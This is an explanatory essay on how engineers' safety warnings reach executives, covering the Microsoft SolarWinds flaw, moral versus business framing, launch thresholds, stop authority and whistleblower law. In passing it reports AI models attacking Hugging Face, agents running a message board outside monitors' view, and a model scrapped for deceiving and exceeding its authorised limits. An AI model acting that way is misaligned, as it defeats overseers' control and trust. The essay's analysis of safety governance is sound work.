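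Another security company, CyberArk, published the flaw in 2017 with a demonstration. Harris raised it again and got the same answers. He left Microsoft in August 2020. That December, the public learned that Russian state hackers had broken into companies and government agencies, many of them through a software supplier called SolarWinds. The hackers used the flaw to take data from several federal agencies, including the one that maintains US nuclear weapons. Microsoft then advised customers to turn off the single login.

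Microsoft didn't dispute ProPublica's findings. It said that protecting customers is always its highest priority, and that its assessment of the flaw had gone through several reviews and matched the industry consensus. It also said it considers how much a fix would disrupt customers and how easily attackers could use a flaw. Its president, Brad Smith, had told the Senate in 2021 that the hackers used this technique in only 15% of the 60 cases Microsoft had identified by then. TechTarget reported that when House members asked Smith about the article the day it came out, he declined to comment because he hadn't read it.

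Harris now works for a competitor, and the managers he describes didn't give their side. But three people who worked with him remember him complaining about the decision at the time. Microsoft's technical argument also had some merit, so commercial motives were probably not the only reason for the delay. Other security researchers were also unconcerned when CyberArk first described the flaw to them, and disabling smart cards meant losing a security measure.

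At least one customer made a different choice once it knew about the flaw. Harris told a senior technology official at the New York Police Department about it, and the official agreed to turn off the single login. The department would have suffered the consequences of a break-in, and it was not competing for a Pentagon contract.

Microsoft doesn't seem to have lost much by waiting. It won a share of the Pentagon contract, and its share price rose 106% between the news of the attack and ProPublica's article, largely because of its cloud and AI products. Nobody knows what would have happened if it had warned customers in 2017, but an executive who had foreseen all of this could still have made a business case for saying nothing. An engineer can win that argument only by persuading the executive to count the customers' losses as well, not by estimating Microsoft's own losses more accurately.

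### When a legal minimum becomes the target

A law can force a company to count harm to outsiders, but it can also give it a reason to do no more than comply. Suppose a rule requires companies to replace their agents' credentials every 90 days, and the payment company faces an expected fine of $1 million for not doing so. The company starts replacing its credential on schedule and the expected fine drops to zero, but each new credential still opens every client's account. If the engineer asks for separate credentials, the executive can reply that the legal department has already approved the system.

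A company can also lose customers by going further than the law requires. According to EconoTimes, Anthropic warns in its prospectus that extra safety testing could affect its competitive position. California's SB 53 penalises developers that break their own published safety frameworks, so a careful lawyer might advise a developer to promise less.

Some evidence suggests that compliance work is replacing broader work on safety and ethics. In *The Structural Failures Thwarting Responsible AI Development*, Donig tracked jobs in "responsible tech", the work of making technology serve human values. Roles focused on ethics fell from 58% of these jobs in 2021 to 8% in 2025, while technical roles focused on compliance rose to 66%. Donig sees this as a retreat from asking what kinds of AI systems companies should build. The remaining ethics jobs are increasingly temporary contracts with no power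 over products, which fits the "compliance theatre" that engineers have described to researchers.

These are shares of a total, though, so they don't show whether the number of ethics jobs fell. If the total had grown about sevenfold, it would have stayed about the same. A compliance engineer may also do more for safety than an ethicist nobody has to listen to.

Microsoft's security boundary is an example of how a formal rule can replace a judgement about danger, even when a company writes the rule itself. In 2018 Harris and a colleague realised that forged credentials would also get past extra login checks, such as codes sent by text message. The flaw was now clearly more dangerous, but the security team had by then written a formal definition of the boundary. The flaw still fell outside it, so the team again declined to act.

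A limit on what a company can lose is harmless if it is high enough. In Shavell's model, a company with enough assets takes at least as much care as a negligence rule demands, and the model assumes the court has set that standard correctly. A company with too few assets takes less care because it has so little to lose. Direct safety rules can avoid this weakness if a company has to meet them before it may operate, whatever it is worth. But regulators have to know which precautions to demand. The company also doesn't pay for the harm that remains after it complies, so it may still launch products that do more harm than good.

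Companies sometimes go further than the law requires. OpenAI voluntarily disclosed its models' attack on Hugging Face. In 2024, after a government review board had called its security culture inadequate, Microsoft tied a third of the individual performance part of bonuses for its 16 most senior people to cybersecurity, Smith told the U.S. House of Representatives. Both companies acted after serious and embarrassing failures, so these cases are weak evidence of what companies do when they haven't had such a failure.

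None of this evidence compares the same companies before and after a rule. A rule could easily make careless companies safer and careful ones less safe. Suppose six companies test their agents for two weeks and four test for ten weeks, and a new law requires five. If all ten settle at five weeks, the average falls from 5.2 weeks to 5. The public could still be much safer, because most of the serious flaws probably turn up in the first few weeks of testing. But an engineer at one of the four careful companies would have five weeks instead of ten to find the rest.

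## Does business language persuade executives better than moral or technical language?

A business case can leave out most of the harm that a failure would do to outsiders. An engineer might still be wise to make one if executives listen mainly to arguments about money, as the usual advice assumes. Employees seem to follow this advice. According to Rice Business, management researcher Scott Sonenshein found that people who want their company to take up a cause mainly argue for it in "work-friendly terms".

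Mayer (2016), in *Does the Moral Case Work at Work?*, called the reluctance to talk about right and wrong at work "moral muteness", and noted that managers have it too. Marc Benioff, the chief executive of Salesforce, cancelled the company's events in Indiana in protest at a state law, but said he had deliberately made a business case because "I'm a CEO. I'm not a pastor". Many of the AI practitioners in *From Values to Frameworks* (2026) also answered ethical questions by talking about the law, company policy or business practice. One software engineer compared AI to a note-taking program used to plan a robbery, and thought the program's maker wasn't to blame. A colleague with a moral concern would first have to persuade him that the question was a moral one.

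Many executives can't judge concerns put in technical language. *Making the Right Thing* (Jung, Saxena and colleagues, 2025) cites research that rated only 3% of executives at the largest listed American companies as AI-literate. The figure must be far higher at frontier developers, where some executives have built models themselves, but even they won't know the details of every product.

Nobody seems to have tested technical, business and moral versions of the same AI safety warning on real executives. The evidence from studies of related questions is mixed.

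### Getting an executive's attention

Executives have more problems than they can think about, so an employee first has to get a problem noticed. *Selling Issues to Top Management* (Dutton and Ashford, 1993) proposed a theory of how middle managers do this, called issue selling. It covers how a manager describes the payoff, ties the issue to the company's strategy, wins colleagues' support and attaches a solution. The paper offered hypotheses for other researchers to test, not findings, and it concerned people two or three levels below the chief executive. Most engineers are further down and have fewer allies.

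A manager can also attach an issue to something the executives already want. Suppose the engineer who worries about forty agents sharing one key presents the repair as part of the preparations for the payroll contract. The repair then gets a budget and a deadline. But if the payroll client pulls out, the executives may drop the repair with the other preparations, even though the agents still share the key.

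Dutton and colleagues followed up the theory in 2001 by asking 42 middle managers at a nonprofit hospital about their attempts to sell issues, according to MIT Sloan Management Review's *Issue Selling in the Organization*. The managers' 82 accounts suggested that how people package an issue, whom they involve and when they raise it all matter. A good time to raise the shared key might be the week after a competitor announces a break-in. However, these were the managers' own theories about what works. A manager whose proposal succeeded may credit the timing of the pitch even if the executive already wanted to do it.

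An engineer's wording in one meeting may matter less than what they have done in the years before it. *Developing Issue-Selling Effectiveness over Time* follows employees at a high-tech manufacturer who spent six years trying to get environmental concerns into the design of new manufacturing processes. They changed their approach a lot as they learned from earlier attempts and gradually built up resources. An engineer who has just joined a company can use the same wording, but won't yet have the standing these employees had built.

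### When moral language worked better

In *The money or the morals?*, Mayer, Ashford and colleagues (2019) tested whether employees are right to favour economic language. They studied people who wanted their company to act on a social issue, such as poverty, health care or the environment. They counted an attempt to persuade a manager as successful if it got the manager to spend time, money, attention or other resources on the issue.

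Three of the four studies were surveys about real attempts to raise social issues with management. In the first, 141 working adults described how they had argued, for example whether they had called the change morally right or said that it fitted the organisation's values. The second matched 88 employees with their managers. The employees described their arguments, and the managers rated how persuasive they had been and said whether the organisation had acted. The third covered 305 such pairs, and the managers said what resources they had given and whether they would have felt guilty about refusing.

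Moral language worked best when employees tied it to the company's mission or values. In the survey of 88 pairs, economic language and moral language that didn't fit the company's values were both less effective. Rice Business' *How To Get Company Buy In For Your Cause* gives the example of a campaign for clean drinking water, which is easier to sell to managers at a water utility than at a paper mill. According to Michigan Ross' *Fostering Social Change at Work Takes More Than Money*, Mayer thinks a moral appeal with no link to the company's values may even backfire, because it shows the manager how little the issue has to do with the company's main work.

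Mayer and colleagues also found that managers' anticipated guilt about refusing helped explain why the combination worked, but a greater desire to do good did not. The effect was probably modest. When Mayer presented early results in 2016, his chart of effectiveness ran only from 5 to 6, so the best and worst combinations seem to have differed by less than a point.

In the two surveys of pairs, managers also reported what happened, so those results don't rely only on the employees' accounts. But in all three surveys employees chose their own words, and may have done so to suit the manager. Suppose 100 sympathetic managers agree to 70% of requests and 100 tough ones agree to 30%, whatever the wording. If 80 of the employees with sympathetic managers and 20 of those with tough managers use moral language, and the rest use business language, moral requests will succeed 62% of the time and business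 requests 38%, even though the wording made no difference.

An experiment can avoid this problem, and the one Mayer and colleagues ran had the opposite result. *Advocating for social issues at work more likely to succeed linking morality* (2019) describes how 170 adults imagined that they were supervisors at a manufacturing company where an employee suggested a green technology. They read business and moral arguments for it and rated how persuasive the employee was. The business arguments did better than the moral ones. Mayer suggests that people in a hypothetical situation may answer as they think a manager ought to, by looking at the bottom line.

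That could be right, but the experiment, which is the strongest test of cause and effect, still favors financial arguments. Mayer and colleagues count it as support for their theory, presumably because moral language did better when it fitted the company's values. That is a narrower claim than saying moral arguments persuade better than financial ones. The surveys support the broader claim only if employees didn't save their moral arguments for managers who already agreed with them.

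Xu and colleagues (2026) combined the results of many studies and found that moral appeals have some effect on behaviour, especially when they also mention social norms or use negative framing, according to the University of Groningen. Xu suspects that moral language may make conflict worse where people are already polarised. At an AI company whose staff are split over whether to speed up or slow down, an executive who hears a moral appeal may mainly learn which side the engineer is on.

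### From social causes to product defects

The people in these surveys raised matters such as local charities, disaster relief, and race and gender at work. A manager who refuses to support disaster relief did not cause the disaster. But if an engineer says it would be wrong to release the medicines assistant, the manager who approved its design may feel accused. Guilt about refusing to help might lead a manager to give money, but a manager who feels guilty about having made something dangerous might look for reasons to doubt the engineer. In an earlier experiment, company directors gave less weight to allegations that threatened their own reputations.

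The sums also differ. A company can support a charity for a few thousand dollars, while delaying the agent that pays invoices would cost up to $18 million. A manager might well pay the smaller amount to avoid feeling guilty, but anyone who approves the larger one has to justify it to others who feel no guilt.

Moral arguments may not persuade executives at frontier developers, even though many of these companies describe safety as part of their mission. The executives may sincerely believe that launching also serves the mission, because it keeps a less careful rival from taking the lead. An engineer will probably get further by quoting a specific promise, such as a test the company has said it will run before every release, because it is much harder for an executive to argue that skipping the test fulfils that promise.

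Moral arguments also work better on some people than on others. In separate research on hiring for diversity, Mayer found no direct effect of the business case across three studies, but it worked better with white male managers, and the moral case worked better with women and managers from minorities. A practitioner in *Strategies for Increasing Corporate Responsible AI Prioritization* (2024) could persuade colleagues who cared deeply about AI safety to care about fairness too, but only as part of making AI good for people in the long term. Arguments about compliance didn't work on them. An executive's explanations of a few past decisions may give an engineer a better guide to which argument will work than any of these averages.

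### When business language worked

People who work on responsible AI often say they have to present their concerns as useful to the business. One practitioner in *Strategies for Increasing Corporate Responsible AI Prioritization* wanted a product to be more transparent, while the team wanted as much data as possible. The practitioner argued that users would talk more to a system they understood, which would give the team more data. This may be a good way to get transparency, but someone worried about privacy would object to the extra data collection.

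A researcher in the survey by Widder and colleagues had a similar success when he steered his managers away from facial identification by pointing to a staff shortage. But that argument left them free to return to facial identification later. If the company had hired five more engineers the next year, his objection would have disappeared, and the managers might never have learned that he was really worried about surveillance.

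Moral arguments had mixed results in the same study. The aid worker who quoted the organisation's code of ethics did roughly what Mayer and colleagues would recommend, and a director responded with a threat. The hospital programmer accused his manager of risking patients' lives for "a pile of money sitting on the table", and management reconsidered the update. But he had also refused to do the work, so the prospect of having to replace him may have influenced management more than his words did.

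Jung and colleagues put ethical questions alongside business ones instead of translating ethics into money. They asked 15 people who develop AI products to form four teams and imagine they worked for an education company choosing among six AI ideas. The recruitment notice didn't mention ethics. Each person rated the ideas on a 15-question form, grouped by whether people would want the product, whether the company could build it and whether it could afford it. The form mixed questions about harm to users, biased errors, misuse and damage to society with questions about revenue and running costs. Each team then compared its ratings and placed the ideas on a grid of risk and benefit.

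All four teams put the same two ideas in the corner for high risk and low benefit. One was a system that would grade teachers, partly from classroom video, and help school districts decide whom to lay off. The other would monitor students' faces and eyes during exams for signs of cheating. The teams thought the first system could benefit school administrators, but not enough to justify the risk to teachers, who would neither use it nor pay for it. A calculation of the company's own expected losses could easily have left those teachers out. Because the form covered harm directly, the teams could consider them without working out what an unfair dismissal would cost the company.

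The study doesn't show that the form changed anyone's mind. Jung and colleagues had no comparison group that judged the ideas without the ethical questions. They had also drawn on a database of AI incidents for the two high-risk ideas, so any sensible team might have rejected both without the form. Nobody's bonus or launch date depended on the result, and the participants had not come up with the ideas. People are probably much less willing to reject an idea they have spent a year on.

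The participants weren't executives either. The few who helped choose real products said that board members or investors often overrode the final decision because they preferred ambitious, high-risk ideas. They also described senior executives who believed enough effort could solve any technical problem, and so dismissed doubts about whether a system would work. The form may therefore help colleagues agree on a warning without making the people above them more likely to accept it.

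### Can talk of money change the question?

An argument about money may change what kind of decision the listener thinks they are making. In *Sanctioning systems, decision frames, and cooperation*, Tenbrunsel and Messick (1999) ran three studies of dilemmas in which each person is tempted to act selfishly, although everyone does better if all cooperate. In the first two, people cooperated less under a weak system of checks and penalties than under none. The second study suggested that this was because the penalties led people to see the choice as a business decision rather than an ethical one.

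For example, suppose a company's engineers spend two days testing every agent before release because other teams rely on them. The company then introduces a $1,000 penalty for skipping the tests and checks one release in twenty. Skipping the tests saves $4,000 of work, and the expected penalty is $50. A team that used to ask whether it was fair to let colleagues down may now compare those two numbers and skip the tests. A large enough penalty would make testing the cheaper choice, so the problem arises when a company puts a price on bad behaviour and sets it too low.

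An engineer could make the same mistake by quoting a small fine. If an engineer at one of the largest developers opens with California's maximum penalty of $1 million per violation, an executive who had thought of the safety framework as a promise may start to see it as a rule that is cheap to break. The engineer would probably do better to say only that the launch would break the company's published commitment.

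Tenbrunsel and Messick studied penalties that applied to the participants, so extending their findings to a colleague's arguments is an extrapolation. Many executives also see a launch as a business decision from the start, so talking about money wouldn't displace an ethical view. With them, a well-supported estimate of a large loss may be the best argument available.

### One warning, written three ways

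The medicines assistant that gets some doses wrong in Spanish shows what an engineer gains and loses with each kind of language. All the figures are invented. In technical language, the engineer might write:

> In our Spanish tests, 24 of 600 conversations about doses (4%) contained a wrong dose, so the true rate is probably between 3% and 6%. In nine of the 24, the model left the English word "once", which means "eleven" in Spanish, in a Spanish sentence. We haven't tested long conversations. Fixing this and retesting will take six weeks.

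Another engineer can check every sentence of this version, and might spot a quick partial fix, such as making the assistant write all doses as numerals. It is also the only version that explains what is wrong. But it contains no request for the executive to act, and 4% sounds small. Someone used to sales figures may conclude that the product works 96% of the time.

A business version might say:

> We expect 75,000 Spanish conversations about doses in the first six weeks. At the current error rate, about 3,000 would contain a wrong dose. If one in 1,000 of those led to a $250,000 claim, we would pay $750,000. We can launch English on time and hold back Spanish for six weeks, which would cost us $400,000 in profit.

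The executive can now compare the delay with the alternative and defend the choice to the finance director. But the argument depends on a guess about how many patients would make a claim. If only one wrong dose in 5,000 led to a claim, the company would expect to pay $150,000, and the same reasoning would favour launching, even though the assistant would still give out 3,000 wrong doses. The last sentence of this version may be the most persuasive. It makes the request smaller, which has little to do with how the engineer describes the danger, and it would improve the other two versions too.

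In moral language, the warning could be:

> We promise patients safe information in their own language. If we launch in Spanish now, we will give patients a wrong dose about 3,000 times before the fix is ready, and most of them won't be able to tell. Some could be badly hurt. We wouldn't do this to our English-speaking patients.

This version starts from the company's own promise, as the research by Mayer and colleagues would suggest, and doesn't depend on whether anyone sues. It makes refusing uncomfortable, but it may also make the executive defensive, especially one who chose the launch date. The executive can also give a moral answer, since about 72,000 of the conversations would contain no wrong dose and some of those patients may have nobody else to ask in Spanish. To reply, the engineer would have to compare the good the assistant does with the harm, or propose sending dose questions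 to a pharmacist in the meantime.

The engineer can use more than one kind of language. Some practitioners in *Strategies for Increasing Corporate Responsible AI Prioritization* succeeded by combining numbers with a story. The engineer could begin with a patient who reads "once" as eleven, say that this kind of failure would produce about 3,000 wrong doses in six weeks, offer to launch in English on time and attach the test results. Including the cost of claims would strengthen the request if the figure is $750,000, but if it is $150,000, the executive might decide that the wrong doses are affordable. An engineer with the lower figure should probably leave it out of the opening and give it honestly if the executive asks.

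## Which arrangements get warnings acted on?

An executive can reject an engineer's warning about the medicines assistant however well it is worded. Organisations can rely less on a single conversation by deciding beforehand what evidence will stop a launch, who can stop it and who is accountable for going ahead. Airlines, hospitals, oil companies and NASA have tried this for decades with mixed results, and AI companies have started to copy parts of it.

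### Thresholds agreed before testing

A team can agree on a limit before the results come in. Suppose the team behind the medicines assistant decides in March that it won't launch in any language with more than one wrong dose per 1,000 conversations. Nobody knows which launch the rule will delay, so nobody has much reason to argue for a loose one. When the Spanish tests show 40 per 1,000 in May, the engineer only has to report the number. An executive can still overrule the limit, but would have to openly abandon something the company had agreed to.

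Under its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI doesn't release a model that reaches the "High" danger level until it has reduced the risk enough, and a model at "Critical" needs safeguards even during development. When OpenAI paused some of its work on Astra in August 2026, its stated reason was only that it "cannot rule out" critical cyberattack skills, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Nobody at OpenAI had to prove that Astra was dangerous, the way Thiokol's engineers had to prove that the cold would make the O-rings fail.

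The threshold didn't determine which safeguards were good enough. OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, 27 days after announcing that pause. The protections listed in OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) may well be adequate, but the company's leaders decided that themselves.

A company can also compare a new model with the previous one. OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra after it did worse than its predecessor on two tests. Saachi Jain, the company's safety head, explained publicly that one tested whether the model stayed within its authorised limits and the other whether it reported its own actions accurately (Kanchwala, 2026, *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*). Such a comparison is easy to defend in a meeting because nobody has to agree on how much deception is acceptable. But if the only rule were that a new model must be no worse than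 the last, a company whose first model was bad could keep releasing bad models.

People can routinely ignore a threshold that everyone has accepted, as airline crews do when landing. A crew must have the right speed, rate of descent and alignment by a set height, often 1,000 feet. If not, they must climb away and try again. The Flight Safety Foundation, a nonprofit, found that crews climbed away in only about 3% of the approaches that missed the criteria. The rest nearly always landed safely, which probably led pilots to think the criteria were stricter than necessary. Their managers rarely objected.

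Teams can also retest until they pass. Suppose the assistant is over the limit, but each test has a 20% chance of missing this. A team that can test up to three times has a 49% chance of getting at least one pass. So the team has to agree on the number of tests in advance, as well as the limit.

A company that sets its own safety threshold can also change it. In 2023, Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next danger level. It replaced that policy in February 2026, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI policy research organisation GovAI. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) now separates what the company will do from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and it doesn't promise to follow the industry-wide recommendations alone. Anthropic's reason is that it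 worries careless rivals would set the pace if it paused and they didn't.

Under the new policy, Anthropic promises to delay its most capable models as needed in two situations. One is when it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. The other is when every relevant competitor can make a strong case that its own models are safe, and Anthropic has yet to match them. Neither applies if a careless rival is close behind, which is the situation Anthropic says it wants to prepare for. In other cases, it says it would "strongly consider" pausing. An engineer who wants a pause in those cases still has to persuade someone, which a threshold was supposed to make unnecessary.

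### Who can stop a launch

In some hospitals, a nurse can stop a doctor without having to persuade the doctor first. *An Intervention to Decrease Catheter-Related Bloodstream Infections in the ICU* (Pronovost et al., 2006) describes a programme in 103 intensive care units, mostly in Michigan. Doctors inserting a catheter into a large vein had to follow a short list of hygiene steps, and staff could stop a doctor who skipped one, except in an emergency. Within 18 months, the average infection rate fell from 7.7 to 1.4 per 1,000 days of catheter use.

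The nurse only has to show that the doctor hasn't washed their hands, not that this patient would catch an infection. The programme also included training and better-organised supplies, and had no comparison group, so nobody can say how much the nurses' authority to stop doctors contributed to the fall in infections. Infections also fell when England tried something similar, but Bion and colleagues (2013) concluded that this was probably part of a wider trend.

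Anyone aboard the Deepwater Horizon oil rig could stop a job they thought unsafe. In April 2010 the crew got worrying results from a pressure test on the well, convinced themselves the cause was harmless and carried on. The well blew out that evening and 11 people died. In a survey of the crew a few weeks earlier, 46% had said that some of their colleagues feared reprisals for reporting unsafe situations, according to the presidential commission that investigated the disaster.

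The rig's crew had to interpret an ambiguous test during an operation that was weeks behind schedule, and anyone who stopped it would have had to explain the delay the next morning. The power to stop work is probably most useful when the person can point to a visible trigger, such as a skipped step, and when stopping delays work by minutes instead of days. Since the July attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI has required staff to pause a run after an alarm unless they can quickly show that the alarm is false. The alarm gives them a visible trigger, but the pause often delays work by more than minutes.

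The authority to stop a release usually lies much higher up. At Anthropic, the Responsible Scaling Officer approves relevant decisions to develop or release models, so on paper a release can't go ahead if that person refuses. OpenAI's safety advisory group only advises, but the board's Safety and Security Committee can delay a release until its safety concerns are resolved, according to OpenAI's (2025) update on its voluntary commitments. At many of the twelve companies that Stelling and colleagues assessed, the published policy doesn't make clear who has the final decision or a veto, so an engineer there may not know whom to convince.

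### A safety line outside the product team

If the head of safety reports to the head of the product, the warnings they give inconvenience the person who decides their pay and promotion. Companies can avoid this by having safety staff report to a different executive or to the board.

NASA had separate safety staff in January 2003, when a piece of foam hit the wing of the space shuttle Columbia during launch. Engineers asked for pictures of the wing in orbit, but managers refused. The shuttle broke up on its return, killing all seven people aboard. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that the safety staff had contributed little to the discussion, and that the programmes they were supposed to check also funded them. It recommended an independent technical authority with its own funding to control safety requirements and any exceptions to them.

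Few AI companies describe anything like this in public. Stelling and colleagues gave Anthropic 75% for having an executive dedicated to risk, but the median score was 0%. Seven of the twelve companies also scored 0% on the role of internal auditors. These scores measure what companies had written down by 2025, so a company with an excellent safety department could score badly if it hadn't published an account of it.

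A safety executive may be independent of the product team but still own shares in the company. Charnock and colleagues therefore propose outside evaluators who have much the same access as employees. They would work inside the company continuously and publish a detailed report at least every quarter. The company could remove sensitive information but not embarrassing findings, and would have to say publicly which recommendations it planned to adopt.

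A serious concern would go first to a named senior employee responsible for safety, then to the board or a similar body if that person didn't resolve it. For Anthropic, that body could be the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of outside trustees who elect a majority of its board. Charnock and colleagues would eventually add a government body for serious cases the company failed to deal with. An employee would then not have to press for a fix alone, because the evaluator could publish the same finding.

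There have been two short trials. In the first, in March 2026, one person from METR spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's systems for monitoring its own AI agents and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. The second was the six-day review at OpenAI after the July attack. Evaluators there couldn't question the model involved or directly see relevant data about the company's systems, and they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable.

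### Written acceptance with a named owner

A company can also require anyone who overrides a warning to sign for that decision, such as an executive who lets forty agents share one access key until June.

Unlike a nod in a meeting, a signed acceptance of a risk shows who accepted it if it later causes harm. It also helps an executive who made a sensible decision and was unlucky, because it records what he or she knew at the time. Requiring a signature may be particularly useful with managers who would otherwise put a concern on a list and let it lapse.

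But signing can become routine. In 1985, after serious damage to an O-ring, NASA put a formal constraint on further shuttle launches. The Rogers Commission found that managers waived it for six flights in a row before Challenger's last flight. Lawrence Mulloy was responsible for the paperwork, but more senior officials didn't know about the constraint or the waivers.

A company could make it harder to keep accepting the same risk by requiring a more senior signature each time. The head of the product might accept the shared key until June, but only the chief executive could extend that acceptance to September, and only the board could extend it to December. Nobody seems to have tested this at AI companies, and it could flood directors with trivial matters if the company applied it to every known fault. Reserving it for risks above a certain size would help, although a manager might then rate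 a risk just below the threshold.

### Anonymous channels

Boeing set up a programme for raising safety concerns anonymously after its 737 Max crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people and authorities found that its culture discouraged whistleblowing. MacLellan reports that a later inquiry by the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) found that employees didn't trust the programme to be truly anonymous. Boeing replied that it had taken important steps to build a safety culture that encourages employees to speak, but "there is more work to do". Employees doubted the programme even though the crashes had given the company strong reason to want them to use it.

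Pilots had a similar doubt in the 1970s, when the FAA began collecting reports of near misses. Many hesitated to confess mistakes to the agency that could take away their licences. In 1976 NASA took over the collection, because it had no power to punish pilots. NASA's staff can phone the reporter for details before removing the name. The FAA also usually waives penalties for an unintentional violation if the pilot reported it to NASA within ten days. Pilots and other aviation workers have since filed more than two million reports.

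This suggests that who reads a report may matter more than whether the writer gives their name. The NASA system also lets someone ask the writer follow-up questions, which may not be possible with a purely anonymous tip. But NASA can only pass on alerts, so the system is much better at finding dangers than at forcing anyone to fix them.

AI companies mostly run their own channels for raising concerns. OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) covers the safety and social effects of the company's technology as well as misconduct at work. It allows anonymous reports and forbids retaliation. AIWI, the whistleblower support group, notes that OpenAI now treats AI safety concerns, such as gaps in pre-release checks for dangerous behaviour, as a separate category. Specialists and senior leaders review these concerns, and the board's safety committee may too. OpenAI has also given its compliance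 team a central role, which partly addresses AIWI's worry about conflicts of interest in the legal department.

Anthropic lets staff choose who receives a report that the company may have broken its safety policy. At least one of the recipients is an executive who doesn't report to the Responsible Scaling Officer. The company promises to investigate promptly, protect the reporter and tell the board about all such reports every quarter, including those it finds groundless. It also promises not to use contracts to stop current or former employees from raising safety concerns in public.

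For other concerns, Anthropic also has an emergency alert system for harmful uses of its services and a general forum where staff can suggest safety improvements. If forty of its agents shared a key, the forum would be the obvious place to report it, but no one is obliged to investigate a post there.

### Training people to speak up, and managers to listen

All of these arrangements need someone to report the number, pull the switch or file the form. Airlines learned from accidents that crew members don't always speak up. In 1994 the US National Transportation Safety Board reviewed 37 major airline accidents in which the crew had played a part, and found that in 31 of them crew members had failed to monitor or challenge a colleague's mistake. Airlines now teach junior pilots to raise concerns and captains to invite them.

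Airline crew members still stay silent despite the training. Bienefeld and Grote (2012), in *Silence That May Kill*, surveyed 1,751 crew members at a European airline, who remembered speaking up in only about half the situations where they had seen a reason to. They had a much clearer duty to object than most software engineers do, and could have died if they were right and kept quiet.

Hospitals have adopted similar training with some success. Neily and colleagues (2010) studied surgery at 108 hospitals run by the US Department of Veterans Affairs. Deaths fell by 18% in a year at the 74 hospitals that had completed a team training programme, and by 7% at the 34 that hadn't yet. The programme taught staff to challenge one another, but it also introduced checklists and short meetings before and after operations. The hospitals weren't assigned at random, so the difference may partly reflect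 which ones started first.

Training people to speak up has worked less well on its own. Raemer and colleagues (2016) ran a randomised experiment with 71 practising anaesthetists, some of whom attended a workshop on speaking up before a simulated operation. Those who attended were no more likely than the others to challenge the surgeon, a nurse or another anaesthetist. An AI company that sends its engineers on a one-hour course and changes nothing else would probably get a similar result.

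Psychological safety seems to depend more on how leaders behave day to day. Edmondson (1996) compared eight hospital units and found about a tenfold difference in recorded drug error rates. The units with more open and approachable leaders recorded more errors, apparently because nurses there were willing to admit them. In a later study of 51 teams at a manufacturer, she found that teams with more psychological safety were more likely to ask for help and discuss mistakes. Both studies are correlational, and eight units is a small sample.

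If she is right, executives can easily misread the number of reports. Suppose one AI team has 20 serious problems and reports 15 of them, while another has 40 and reports 5. An executive who rewards teams for few reports would favour the second team, and the first would soon learn to report fewer of its problems.

### What is in force and what companies have promised

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest frontier developers to let certain employees report dangers anonymously inside the company. The developer must tell the reporter every month what it has found and done. At least every quarter, it must also share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors, except any whom a report accuses.

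SB 53 also bars frontier developers from punishing these employees for reporting to the state's attorney general, a federal authority or someone in the company with the power to investigate. If an employee shows that their report contributed to a dismissal, the employer must show by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. This helps with the worst problem in such cases, which is that only the employer knows why it acted.

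The law protects only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, and only when they report a breach of the law or a specific danger of catastrophe, such as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people. It almost certainly doesn't cover the engineer on the medicines assistant, though California's older whistleblower law may protect someone who reports an ordinary legal violation.

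The two OpenAI employees who emailed executives about weak monitoring might have qualified, depending on their jobs. A report through the internal channel would have reached directors as well as the executives who had already refused. But the attack on Hugging Face came less than seven weeks after the agents' message board was first seen, so directors who saw such reports once a quarter could have learned of the board too late.

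The European Union's 2019 Whistleblower Directive requires employers with at least 50 workers to have an internal reporting channel. They must acknowledge a report within seven days and normally have three more months to say what they have done about it. A worker may also go straight to the authorities. Since August 2026, the directive has explicitly protected workers who report breaches of the AI Act. It covers far more employees than SB 53 does, but only when they have reasonable grounds to think that someone is breaking EU law, so it offers little help to an engineer who discovers a danger that no rule forbids.

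Companies' own safety policies go further in places, but they are weak guarantees. Stelling and colleagues scored the twelve published policies against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that combined the best practices from all twelve would have scored 54%. Phrases such as "may consider" made it hard to predict what a company would do, and some promises had become weaker over time without a clear explanation. Anthropic has since rewritten its policy, so its score may be out of date.

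On 29 September 2026, several companies signed voluntary commitments with President Trump, according to Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026). On 3 December, the White House announced that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, according to Reuters's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later, so the auditors may start before anyone has settled what they should check. Several of these companies already have safety teams, and what the new teams add will depend on whom they report to and whether they can stop anything.

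The chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI have also promised to host embedded evaluators. Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft have expressed general support without making a commitment. Illinois's SB 315 requires large frontier developers to hire an independent auditor every year to check whether they comply with the law.

| Arrangement | Status in early December 2026 | Main weakness |
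| --- | --- | --- |
| SB 53's internal channel and protection from retaliation | In force since January 2026 | Covers few employees and only extreme risks |
| EU protection for reporting breaches of the AI Act | In force since August 2026 | Doesn't cover dangers that are legal |
| Companies' own thresholds and reporting policies | In use | The company can rewrite them |
| White House safety teams and auditors | Promised by 31 December 2026 | Voluntary, with standards still to come |
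| Continuous embedded evaluators | Promised after two short trials | The company controls access |

An engineer deciding whether to speak up this month can rely only on the arrangements in the first two rows, and to some extent on the third. In California, SB 53 makes the third somewhat stronger because the state can fine a large developer for breaking its own published safety framework.

### When the answer is still no

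Sometimes an engineer raises a concern through every internal route and the company goes ahead anyway. The engineer can then stay, take the concern to a regulator or the press, or resign.

When Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, he complained that Anthropic and OpenAI, his previous employer, were both gambling with people's lives by racing to build AI that improves itself. According to Nolan, he said that staff at OpenAI, unlike those at Anthropic, "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes". His objection to the race was much broader than a flaw in one product, so no threshold or reporting line could have settled it without stopping Anthropic's main project.

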